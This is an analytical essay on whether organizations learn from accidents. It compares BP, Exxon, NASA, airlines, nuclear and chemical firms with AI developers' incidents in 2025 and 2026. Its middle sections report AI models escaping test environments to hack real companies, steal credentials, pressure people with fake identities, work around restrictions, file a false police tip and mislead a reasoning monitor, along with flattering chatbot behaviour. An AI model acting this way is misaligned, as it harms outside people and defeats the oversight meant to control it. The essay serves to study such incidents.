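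BP spent over $1 billion on the Texas City refinery, let an independent expert monitor its progress, and began introducing a company-wide management system in 2008. But in October 2009 the federal workplace safety regulator proposed a record $87 million fine because it had found many hazards at the refinery that BP had agreed to fix but hadn't. BP disputed this.

Six months later, on 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The presidential commission on the spill found that the well was nearly six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. Many of the decisions that increased the danger had also saved time. Executives were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work.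 Baker's panel had warned BP about relying on this kind of measure.

One objection to the usual lesson, that Exxon changed and BP buffered, is that the two firms faced different risks. BP was the largest producer in the deep waters of the Gulf, so it had more chances of a blowout there. If two companies are equally careful but one drills twice as many dangerous wells, that company has a two-in-three chance of having the next disaster. BP's contractors also made serious mistakes at Macondo, and the commission thought the problems extended across the industry.

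Exxon continued to have accidents. In September 1998, an explosion at an Exxon subsidiary's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and left most of the state of Victoria without gas for about two weeks. The company blamed one of its operators. A royal commission rejected that explanation and found that the company had not trained its operators to recognize the danger. It described the manuals for Exxon's celebrated management system as repetitive and circular, and much of their language as "impenetrable". About six months before the explosion, Exxon's own auditors had concluded that the system was working well there. In 2015, an explosion at Exxon's refinery in Torrance, California, threw a 40-ton piece of debris that narrowly missed a tank of highly toxic acid.

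At Longford, then, Exxon's system was at least partly disconnected from how people worked. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that Exxon changed how it ran operations that had not yet failed, while BP put most of its effort into the refineries that had. Shareholders who later sued BP argued that its new system did not cover rigs owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon.

### Four tests

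Announcements are weak evidence of change because nearly every developer makes them. A good test is one that a buffering developer would usually fail. Suppose half of all developers change after an incident and half only buffer. If 95 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second publish a list of repairs, seeing a list should raise our estimate that a developer has changed from 50 to only 51 percent. If 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second let outsiders inspect their repairs, seeing an inspection should raise the estimate from 50 to 80 percent.

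One sign of real change is that the repair alters the core work, which at an AI developer is how staff train, test and release models. A new committee or a rewritten policy may lead to such changes, but it isn't one itself. How much of the core work changes also matters, because BP's record suggests that a thorough change in one part of a company can leave the cause of the next accident untouched.

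A change is more likely to be real if the company gives up money, time or customers to make it, because a company that only wants to calm its critics has little reason to do so. But Meyer and Rowan point out that organizations also spend heavily on appearances, as when a university hires a Nobel Prize winner. Some of the best repairs also require little sacrifice.

One sign of real change is that outsiders can check it. Meyer and Rowan expected organizations that depend on appearances to avoid inspection, so a company that invites it gives some evidence of good faith. The inspectors need to be able to choose what they look at and to publish bad news. Exxon's own staff carried out its audit at Longford, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program, had no outside check in its early years.

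Whether a new safety procedure survives the next deadline is usually the slowest of the four questions to answer. It is probably also the most revealing, because every safety step seems harder to justify when a project is late. The test is informative only if the procedure is inconvenient at the time. If a model passes its review easily and ships on schedule, we learn little about what the company would have done if the model had failed.

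### OpenAI's flattering model

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, encouraged bad ideas and validated people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. It said that several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Results from automated tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

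OpenAI promised to build tests for flattery, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release. This altered the core work because it changed how the company decides what to release. Outsiders could check some of it, since OpenAI published test results on flattery when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The results showed a marked improvement over GPT-4o.

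Many users disliked GPT-5's cooler manner, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It also made GPT-5 friendlier and said its tests showed no increase in flattery. So the fix survived the next release, but customers quickly pushed in the other direction. OpenAI did not finally remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

Whether the problem recurred depends on how one defines it. No later update caused the same sudden change. But a lawsuit filed in August 2025 alleged that GPT-4o had dangerously validated a teenager's suicidal thoughts in conversations before the April update. OpenAI denies responsibility for the teenager's death. If the allegation about the model's behavior is true, withdrawing the update removed the most visible excessive validation but left much of the tendency in place.

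### xAI and Grok

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorization. It promised to publish the instructions, require a review before any employee could change them, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler. xAI afterwards deleted outdated instructions that had been active for 16 hours in a separate piece of code. The review process had either not covered that code or not caught the problem. xAI released Grok's next version, Grok 4, the day after the Hitler posts and did not say that anyone had considered delaying it.

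In the third and larger failure, which began in late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, got Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. Musk blamed users who made illegal requests and said people sometimes tricked Grok into unexpected behavior. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this simply turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Five days later, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. When Reuters reporters tested Grok afterwards, it still complied with most of their requests, even when they told it the people shown had not consented.

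All three repairs changed what Grok was told or who could use a feature. As far as xAI has disclosed, none changed how the company tests a product before release. The technical faults were different, xAI arguably fixed each one, and bad luck could explain three accidents in eight months. Publishing the instructions was a real step toward letting outsiders check, but it was of limited use in July, when the fault lay in other code, and in January, when the problem was an image tool with weak limits.

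### Meta's August disclosure

Meta has told the public little about its incident. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, first reported that a model called Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a hacking test, broken into another company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the break-in to Fortune (2026). According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said the break-in happened because Irregular, the outside company that ran the test, had accidentally left the model with internet access.

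That explains how the model got out, but not why it then attacked a real company. WUWM (2026) reported that Meta would not disclose more about what the model did, and that Zuckerberg announced a preview of a new coding agent on the day of the statement. On 7 August Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent Meta a long list of questions, including whether Meta had told the model not to break the rules, whether anybody had been watching the test, whether earlier models had done anything similar, and what the company was changing as a result. She asked for answers by 7 September.

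Her questions cover most of what the four tests require. Meta's August statement did not describe a repair, so there was nothing to test. Meta may have made good changes in private. An ongoing investigation is a fair reason to withhold details for a few weeks, but it becomes a weaker one with each month that passes.

### Anthropic revises its explanation

Anthropic also used Irregular and ran into the same kind of error. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how it began searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all such tests the same day. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed. In one case, Claude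 Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of a simulation. If that explanation is right, sealing the test environments properly would have solved most of the problem.

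By 9 September Anthropic no longer believed its July diagnosis. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the attack and made it clearer that it was using the real internet. The model admitted that it might be doing harm, but carried on much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July based on what Claude said it believed. If Anthropic had redesigned its training around the July diagnosis, it would probably have worked on the wrong problem.

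A separate case supports the revised explanation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, so an accidental connection could not be blamed for what the model did. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one scheme, it created fake online identities to pressure people into accepting malicious code, according to a news report reposted by Representative Ted Lieu's office. The behavior was not unique to Anthropic's models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reports that two of the 19 unsanctioned actions the institute recorded involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

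Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists the main repairs. Anthropic paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. It built a monitor that can block a model's attempt to escape before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. It asked outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and the task can be solved. It also asked them to give the model explicit limits, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.

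These measures changed the core work, and Anthropic lost several weeks of some kinds of training as a result. Other measures in the same document came too early to be lessons from the incidents. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Anthropic says the security drive missed evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments, where all the break-ins it had found took place. These included a fourth break-in, from January, that its first search had overlooked. BP's reforms had a similar gap if its shareholders were right about contractors' rigs.

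Anthropic also found a small case of decoupling in its training process, where a review that existed on paper had less effect in practice. Automated monitors had flagged training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, but staff sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. This may matter a good deal, because when Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems in simulations. However, Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's behavior to any single cause in training.

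The repairs have not removed the behavior. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The models said, correctly, that they thought the exercise was simulated, so nobody knows how well these figures predict their behavior on the real internet. Anthropic's live monitors caught the behavior reliably. But a different monitor, which reads models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

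On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms and got around access restrictions, in some cases on government websites. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the summer's break-ins. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practicing tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip to a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that this happened on 18 July, that police records had marked the tip as spam, and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them in October. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead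 of stopping. It said it was changing its training, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The false tip came before the August repairs, so it was a late discovery rather than a recurrence. But it suggests that those repairs were too narrow, because Anthropic had concentrated on hacking tests, where the trouble first appeared, and the false tip happened during an ordinary web task. The October suspension widened the search, much as Cyert and March would have predicted. The suspension has drawbacks for both safety and business. Tests without the live internet are less realistic and may miss the behavior they are meant to find, and customers want models that can use the web, so Anthropic will be under pressure to restore access.

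METR's agreement with Anthropic over the break-ins is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It covers records from outside the incident period and lets employees share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December.

Giving outside reviewers access to evidence does not guarantee that the public will see it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was based only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying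 that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the redactions, but readers have to take its judgment largely on trust.

### Comparing the repairs

The table applies the four tests to each developer, including OpenAI's measures after the Hugging Face attack.

| Repair | Alters core work? | Costs something? | Can outsiders check? | Survived a deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
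| OpenAI, GPT-4o | Yes, in release decisions | A little | Partly, through published test results | Mostly |
| xAI, Grok | Hardly | Little | Published instructions only | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown | Unknown | Not from its August statement | Unknown |
| Anthropic, summer and October | Yes, in testing and some training | Weeks of paused work, less realistic tests | Partly, through METR | Too early to tell |
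| OpenAI, after July 2026 | Yes, in monitoring | About 20 percent more computing power for monitored work | The models more than the company | Monitoring outlasted Astra's release |

Anthropic's record on deadlines is mixed outside these repairs. In February, it dropped its promise to pause when keeping it might have become expensive. In November, it delayed training its next model, although no incident had forced it to.

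Developers that disclose a lot do better on these tests, but they also give critics more to criticize. Anthropic searched 481 million records and published what it found, so it has a longer list of known failures than Meta, which may have searched less thoroughly or told the public less. A count of reported incidents would therefore make the most thorough developer look worse. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, which would make the lists easier to compare. Until developers do this, silence is weak evidence of buffering, because a developer that had made a costly and effective repair would usually gain by showing it, though it might have legal or security reasons to wait.

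## How long the lessons last

In December 2026 the repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic were only a few months old, so no one could know yet whether they would last. Older industries have longer records, so researchers can compare many airlines, drug companies or rocket makers over many accidents to estimate how much a firm improves after a failure and how quickly the improvement fades. They seldom see inside these firms, so they mostly use a firm's later failure rate to infer what it has learned.

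### Knowledge that builds up and decays

The standard model treats an organization's knowledge as a stock, like water in a leaky tank. Some of it drains away each month, and new experience adds to what is left:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + new experience

K(t) is the stock in month t, and λ is the share of last month's stock that the organization keeps. If λ is 0.9 and nothing new comes in, 90 percent is left after one month, 81 percent after two, and about 28 percent (0.9 multiplied by itself 12 times) after a year. To keep its stock constant, the organization has to replace a tenth of it every month. Small differences in λ add up:

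| Kept each month | Left after 6 months | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 28% | 8% | 7 months |
| 95% | 74% | 54% | 29% | 14 months |
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 79% | Nearly 6 years |

Researchers construct K from a firm's past production or accidents because they can't observe it directly. They try different values of λ and keep the one that best predicts how the firm performed next. The estimate of λ therefore depends a lot on the quality of the records.

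The best-known early estimate came from the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that a yard that stopped building would have kept only about 3 percent of its knowledge after a year. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used the original records in the National Archives to account for changes in what the yards were building, and found far less forgetting, perhaps none. Some of the apparent loss of skill may have come from yards switching to different ships.

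### Failed rockets and successful ones

Peter Madsen, who also worked on the airline studies, and Vinit Desai studied orbital rocket launches in *Failing to Learn?* (2010) to find out whether organizations learn from failure, success or both. They chose launches because failures are fairly common and hard to mistake for successes. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not.

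After a year, an organization still had 89 percent of the knowledge it had gained from a failure, but 34 percent of what it had gained from a success. At those rates, it would lose half of what it learned from a failure in almost six years, and half of what it learned from a success in less than eight months.

The difference may come from what people do after a failure or a success. According to strategy+business, a failure makes an organization document the reasons and assign responsibility, which puts the lessons into a form others can use. After a success, engineers may not write down what they noticed. Madsen and Desai also found that organizations learned poorly from small failures and near misses, as OpenAI did in May and June 2026.

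Rockets are a less encouraging example than this suggests. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 5 percent of orbital launches still fail, and that the rate has not improved significantly in fifty years. Individual organizations could still be learning if early failures by new companies and new rockets are keeping the overall rate up. But some of their apparent improvement may not be learning. An organization will usually do better after an unlucky run of failures, whatever it does, and those that keep failing may go out of business and drop out of the later data.

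### Which accidents teach the most

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, tested whether airlines learn more from accidents with one cause or from those with several. They studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance.

They measured variety as −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. An accident with a single cause scores 0, and one with four causes in four different categories scores 1.39. They then tested whether an airline's score over the previous three years predicted its rate of accidents and incidents the next year, after adjusting for its size, age and profits, the number and severity of its earlier events, and the growth of the industry.

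The average rate was 4.07 per 100,000 departures. Airlines whose individual events had more varied causes, by one standard deviation, had 0.88 fewer. Airlines whose causes varied more from one event to the next had 1.66 fewer, or about 40 percent of the average. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of past events went with only about 0.2 fewer. These effects are hard to separate completely because airlines that had more accidents also tended to have more varied ones.

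Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied accidents make it harder to blame the pilot and stop there. An airline executive told them about two accidents within a year that seemed unrelated. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to put covers back on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. When the airline examined the two together, it realized its emphasis on leaving on time had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics.

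Anthropic got some of this variety in 2026 from the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which had nothing to do with hacking tests.

The airline study also gives a rough idea of how long lessons last. Haunschild and Sullivan tried counting events from the previous year, from the previous three years, and from all years since 1983. Three years worked best, with last year's events at full weight and those from the two years before at two-thirds and one-third. This decay is much faster than what Madsen and Desai found for rocket failures. However, the main results barely changed when the other periods were used, so three years is a loose estimate.

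In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, roughly the rate its managers would consider normal. A railroad learned more from its own operations and accidents when its accident rate was close to that level, and more from other railroads' experience when the rate was well above or below it.

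Baum and Dahlin's explanation is that managers refine what they already do when they are near their target and look elsewhere for ideas when they are not. If so, a developer that has just had a serious incident should be unusually willing to learn from its competitors, but probably only until its record looks normal again.

### Why firms swing back

A firm that forgets the lessons of an accident can return to its earlier priorities and then have another accident. Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed a theory of this cycle from NASA's two shuttle disasters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and tested it on drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015).

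The study covered every firm that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004. Of the 146 firms, 48 had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons or having to add a boxed warning to its label, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). After an error, firms applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to new clinical trials, but this caution faded over time. Polidoro said nothing in the sample supported the idea that a firm can be equally good at safety and at a competing goal.

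The swing seems real, but its cause is less certain. Regulators can require new trials after a safety problem, and a firm that has lost a profitable drug may have less money to invent others. Together, these effects would raise testing and lower patenting even if the firm's priorities stayed the same. Testing may have declined later because the firm had completed the required trials.

UT Austin News lists several causes of forgetting, including staff turnover, reorganization, new executives, pressure from investors and long periods without an error. The evidence for turnover is mixed. Argote and her colleagues tested whether hiring and departures explained the shipyards' loss of knowledge and found no significant effect. Departures probably do the most damage when nobody has written the lesson down or built it into a procedure.

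Attention to an incident is harder to preserve than documents about it. Reporters and officials move on to other subjects. According to *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review, early success in preventing another failure also gives an organization a false sense of security. New products and cost cuts then seem more urgent.

*A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, by Liu and Triantis, simulates how a firm learns from serious errors and later forgets. A serious error raises the firm's attention to safety, and its knowledge slowly rises to match. The knowledge makes errors less likely, but without errors the attention fades, and the knowledge then declines too. Eventually another error becomes likely and the cycle begins again. The simulation uses no new data, so it can't confirm that firms behave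 this way. But it does suggest a problem for careful firms, which have fewer failures of their own to learn from.

A period without incidents is also weaker evidence that a repair worked than it seems. Suppose a developer thinks a repair is equally likely to have cut the chance of a serious incident from 5 percent a month to 1 percent or to have done nothing. After a year without an incident, its confidence that the repair worked should rise only from 50 to 62 percent, because even a useless repair would leave a 54 percent chance of such a year.

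### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after the Challenger disaster. It redesigned the booster joints that had failed, gave crews pressure suits and a way to bail out during a glide, and stopped using the shuttle to launch commercial satellites. It also moved control of the program from Houston to its Washington headquarters and created a safety office there, whose head reported to NASA's administrator.

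The next 87 flights returned safely. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's culture and organization as much weight as the foam.

The Board found that NASA had come to treat foam much as it had once treated burned seals. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to hit it, but foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures, and staff increasingly regarded this as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the tank of another shuttle, Atlantis, struck a booster. NASA kept flying and extended the deadline for explaining the foam loss until after Columbia's launch. According to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School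 researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai says NASA responded weakly because it considered the Atlantis flight a success.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not try to get them. The engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, as engineers had on the night before the Challenger launch.

Some of the 1986 reforms had eroded by then. NASA returned control of the program to Houston in 1996. The shuttle's workforce shrank by about 40 percent between 1993 and 2002, while a single contractor took over much of the daily work. Managers were also hurrying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and NASA gave some of them a screen saver that counted down to the date.

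Other reforms had been weak from the start. The 1986 commission had wanted an independent safety organization, but NASA never really had one. The Board found that the headquarters safety office had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in NASA. Those staff were still funded by the programs they were checking.

The redesigned joints lasted much better. None failed in the shuttle's remaining 110 flights, through budget cuts, reorganizations and several changes of leadership. Once NASA had built the lesson into the boosters, nobody had to keep caring about it. But the redesign was a single-loop correction, which could prevent only a repeat of the same kind of accident. The broader reforms might have made NASA take the foam seriously, but they didn't last as long.

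### Lessons that nobody carries out

The decay model assumes that an organization acts on what it knows. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organizations often fail to do so. They write that people knew beforehand of the hazards behind disasters such as Challenger, Chernobyl and Bhopal, but that social, political and economic pressures kept organizations from acting. They see the same conditions in AI development, including constant rushing, a reluctance to hear bad news, and safety routines that staff treat as ends in themselves.

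Like Barkett and colleagues, Kroll and colleagues chose cases that ended in disaster. Following every repair an organization planned is a better way to examine the gap between knowing and acting. Pope and Sillito (2026) did this at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia and publishes its incident reports and nearly all of its engineering work.

Pope and Sillito collected 477 reports on software incidents from 2015 to 2024, with 1,362 proposed repairs. Thirty percent of the proposals did not link to any record of further work. For the rest, they followed 810 tasks and compared them with 492 ordinary ones.

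| | Tasks after an incident | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 73% | 62% |
| Still open | 17% | 18% |
| Given one of the two highest priorities at first | 32% | 12% |
| Median time to close | 68 days | 29 days |
| Slowest quarter took more than | 447 days | 133 days |

The higher completion rate is less impressive than it looks, because engineers closed many of the ordinary tasks as duplicates or mistakes. The delays are more surprising, given that Wikimedia's engineers treated the repairs as important. They usually closed the few emergencies within a day, but otherwise they did not finish higher-priority tasks any faster.

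Some repairs needed long investigations or had to wait for other steps. Others competed with new projects for engineers' time, and engineers forgot a few because nobody clearly owned them. More than half of the code changes were to the settings for Wikimedia's servers, so many of the lessons were built into the system. Pope and Sillito did not test whether the repairs prevented later incidents. Wikimedia is also only one organization, and it has no shareholders and is not racing to release a product.

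### What carries over to AI developers

A developer that took as long as Wikimedia would often finish a repair just in time for the next model. OpenAI decided on 1 September 2026 that Astra was safe enough to release. A 68-day repair that began that day would have been ready on 8 November. By 17 November, Epoch AI was comparing Astra's successor with rival models.

AI developers replace their models quickly, while an airline can fix a part and keep flying the same aircraft for twenty years. A developer that corrects a model's behavior with some extra training may therefore have to do so again when it trains the next model from the beginning. The lesson lasts only if it is in something the developer reuses, such as its training data, monitoring system or release rules.

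Staff who remember an incident also soon become a small share of a fast-growing company. If a developer doubles in size every year and 15 percent of its existing staff leave each year, then two years after an incident only 18 percent of its employees will have been there when it happened. Even without growth, the people who know the most may leave or change jobs, as several of OpenAI's safety staff did between July and October.

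In other ways, developers are better placed to learn than airlines. Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 attack under altered conditions, which is close to rerunning a crash with one of the pilot's decisions changed, something a crash investigator can't do. Developers have had few serious incidents, but they can learn much more from each one, and their logs contain many smaller failures to compare it with.

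Developers can also turn an incident into a test and run it on every later model. OpenAI did this with the July attack, and Astra did far better on the test than GPT-5.6 Sol did without its usual safeguards. Such a test is more like NASA's redesigned joint than its safety office, because it still works after everyone who remembers the incident has left.

Such tests can lose their value in other ways. A newer model may recognize that the situation is artificial, as Anthropic's model did in its simulated exercise. Developers may also train a model until it passes without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Someone still has to hold back a model that fails, which again depends on people paying attention.

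A test built from one incident may also be too narrow. Haunschild and Sullivan found that an airline's past accidents of one type reduced later accidents of that type only when each past accident had a single cause. The Hugging Face attack had several causes, including the rewards in training and the responders who let the test continue.

Kroll and colleagues would expect this, because they think safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who run it, and that testing a model can't establish it. They go too far when they reject the idea that AI itself can be a source of disaster, because the difference between Sol and Astra in OpenAI's test suggests that a model's own tendencies matter a good deal. But a perfect score wouldn't show whether anyone will respond to the next alert.

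The general findings from older industries probably apply to AI developers better than the numbers do. At AI developers too, attention very likely fades and staff learn less from lucky escapes than from public failures. But the 89 percent for rockets and the three years for airlines come from industries whose technology changes slowly, and airlines also have independent investigators who publish the causes of accidents. Frontier developers are too few, and have had too few serious incidents, to estimate a rate for them.

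It is also too early to see much decay. From July, when OpenAI discovered the attack, to early December, a company that keeps 99 percent of its knowledge each month would have lost about 4 percent, and one that keeps 90 percent would have lost about 38 percent. Outsiders cannot measure the loss precisely enough to tell the two apart, particularly while the incident is still in the news.

The big national carriers were the only airlines that did not benefit from variety in their own accidents, and the same may be true of the largest AI developers. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that complex organizations have more internal politics and more divisions between departments, so one department doesn't know what another has found. This fits OpenAI's failure to pass on what one team saw in May.

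The big carriers did improve as the whole airline industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan measured that experience by the total miles all airlines had flown, so better aircraft and stricter rules may explain as much of the improvement as what the airlines learned from one another.

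## When the whole industry responds: joint bodies, regulators and courts

Airlines have a selfish reason to care about one another's accidents. Passengers who read about a crash may become nervous about flying in general, and few of them can judge whether another airline is any safer. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett (2002) call an industry's reputation a commons because all its firms share it and any one of them can damage it by being careless, as one herder can ruin a shared pasture by overgrazing. Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten (1994) found that the shares of 47 other American chemical companies also fell after Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas in December 1984 and killed thousands of people.

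After a serious incident at one firm, another can try to persuade outsiders that it is different, or it can join its rivals to make them all safer. Suppose there are five AI developers, and a serious incident at any of them costs each of the five $2 billion in lost business. A precaution costs a developer $300 million a year and lowers its own annual chance of an incident by five percentage points. On average, this saves that developer only $100 million a year, so none will adopt it alone. If all five adopt it, each saves $500 million a year, more than the $300 million it spends. But a developer that skips the precaution while the other four pay for it still saves $400 million a year without spending anything, so an agreement without enforcement will tend to fail. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the same argument about preparing for AI emergencies,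 where the benefits are spread widely and the costs fall on whoever does the work.

AI developers only partly share a reputation. A bank that no longer trusts OpenAI's agents can buy Anthropic's instead, so one developer's failure can help another. Voters and legislators are less likely to distinguish between developers, especially since Anthropic and Meta admitted to similar break-ins. Developers should therefore find it easier to cooperate on problems that might lead to regulation of them all than on problems that mainly drive customers away from one of them.

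### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

Before July 2026, some AI security experts had said that governments would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake but recovered in time. Engineers at the company that built both reactors wanted to warn other plants, but the warning never went out.

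Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, partly to pass on such warnings. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*, because operators believed that another accident anywhere could close all their plants. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of roughly twenty people, many on loan from other utilities, to watch the staff at work, and then grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but in the years Rees studied, its president read them out to the industry's assembled chief executives, company by company.

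Financial pressure added to the embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor, so a careless plant is a financial risk to every other operator.

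Peer pressure still sometimes failed. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and its two top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the NRC's power to carry out threats that INPO could not enforce itself.

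In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010 the typical number was zero. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same period and operators gained experience. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving about a centimeter of steel. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed it.

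### Chemical firms after Bhopal

The American chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow its codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbors. They assessed their own progress, and a decade later the association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox (2000) tested the program with federal records of toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Members improved more slowly than non-members, even though they started out dirtier and so should have had more easy improvements to make. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

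Later research only partly confirmed this. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) found that plants owned by Responsible Care members released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the program. But in a separate study, they found that the program reduced accidents by about 69 percent, or three a year for every hundred plants. Both estimates depend on statistical corrections for the kind of firm that joins, so the exact figures are uncertain.

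The two results are less contradictory than they look, because an explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while routine and mostly legal pollution draws little attention to any of them. Members seem to have cooperated on preventing accidents, which threatened their shared reputation, and neglected pollution. Barnett and King (2008) found that after the program began, an accident at one chemical firm did less damage to the share prices of the others. The program may therefore have buffered the whole industry, at least on pollution, by protecting members' reputations without making them cleaner.

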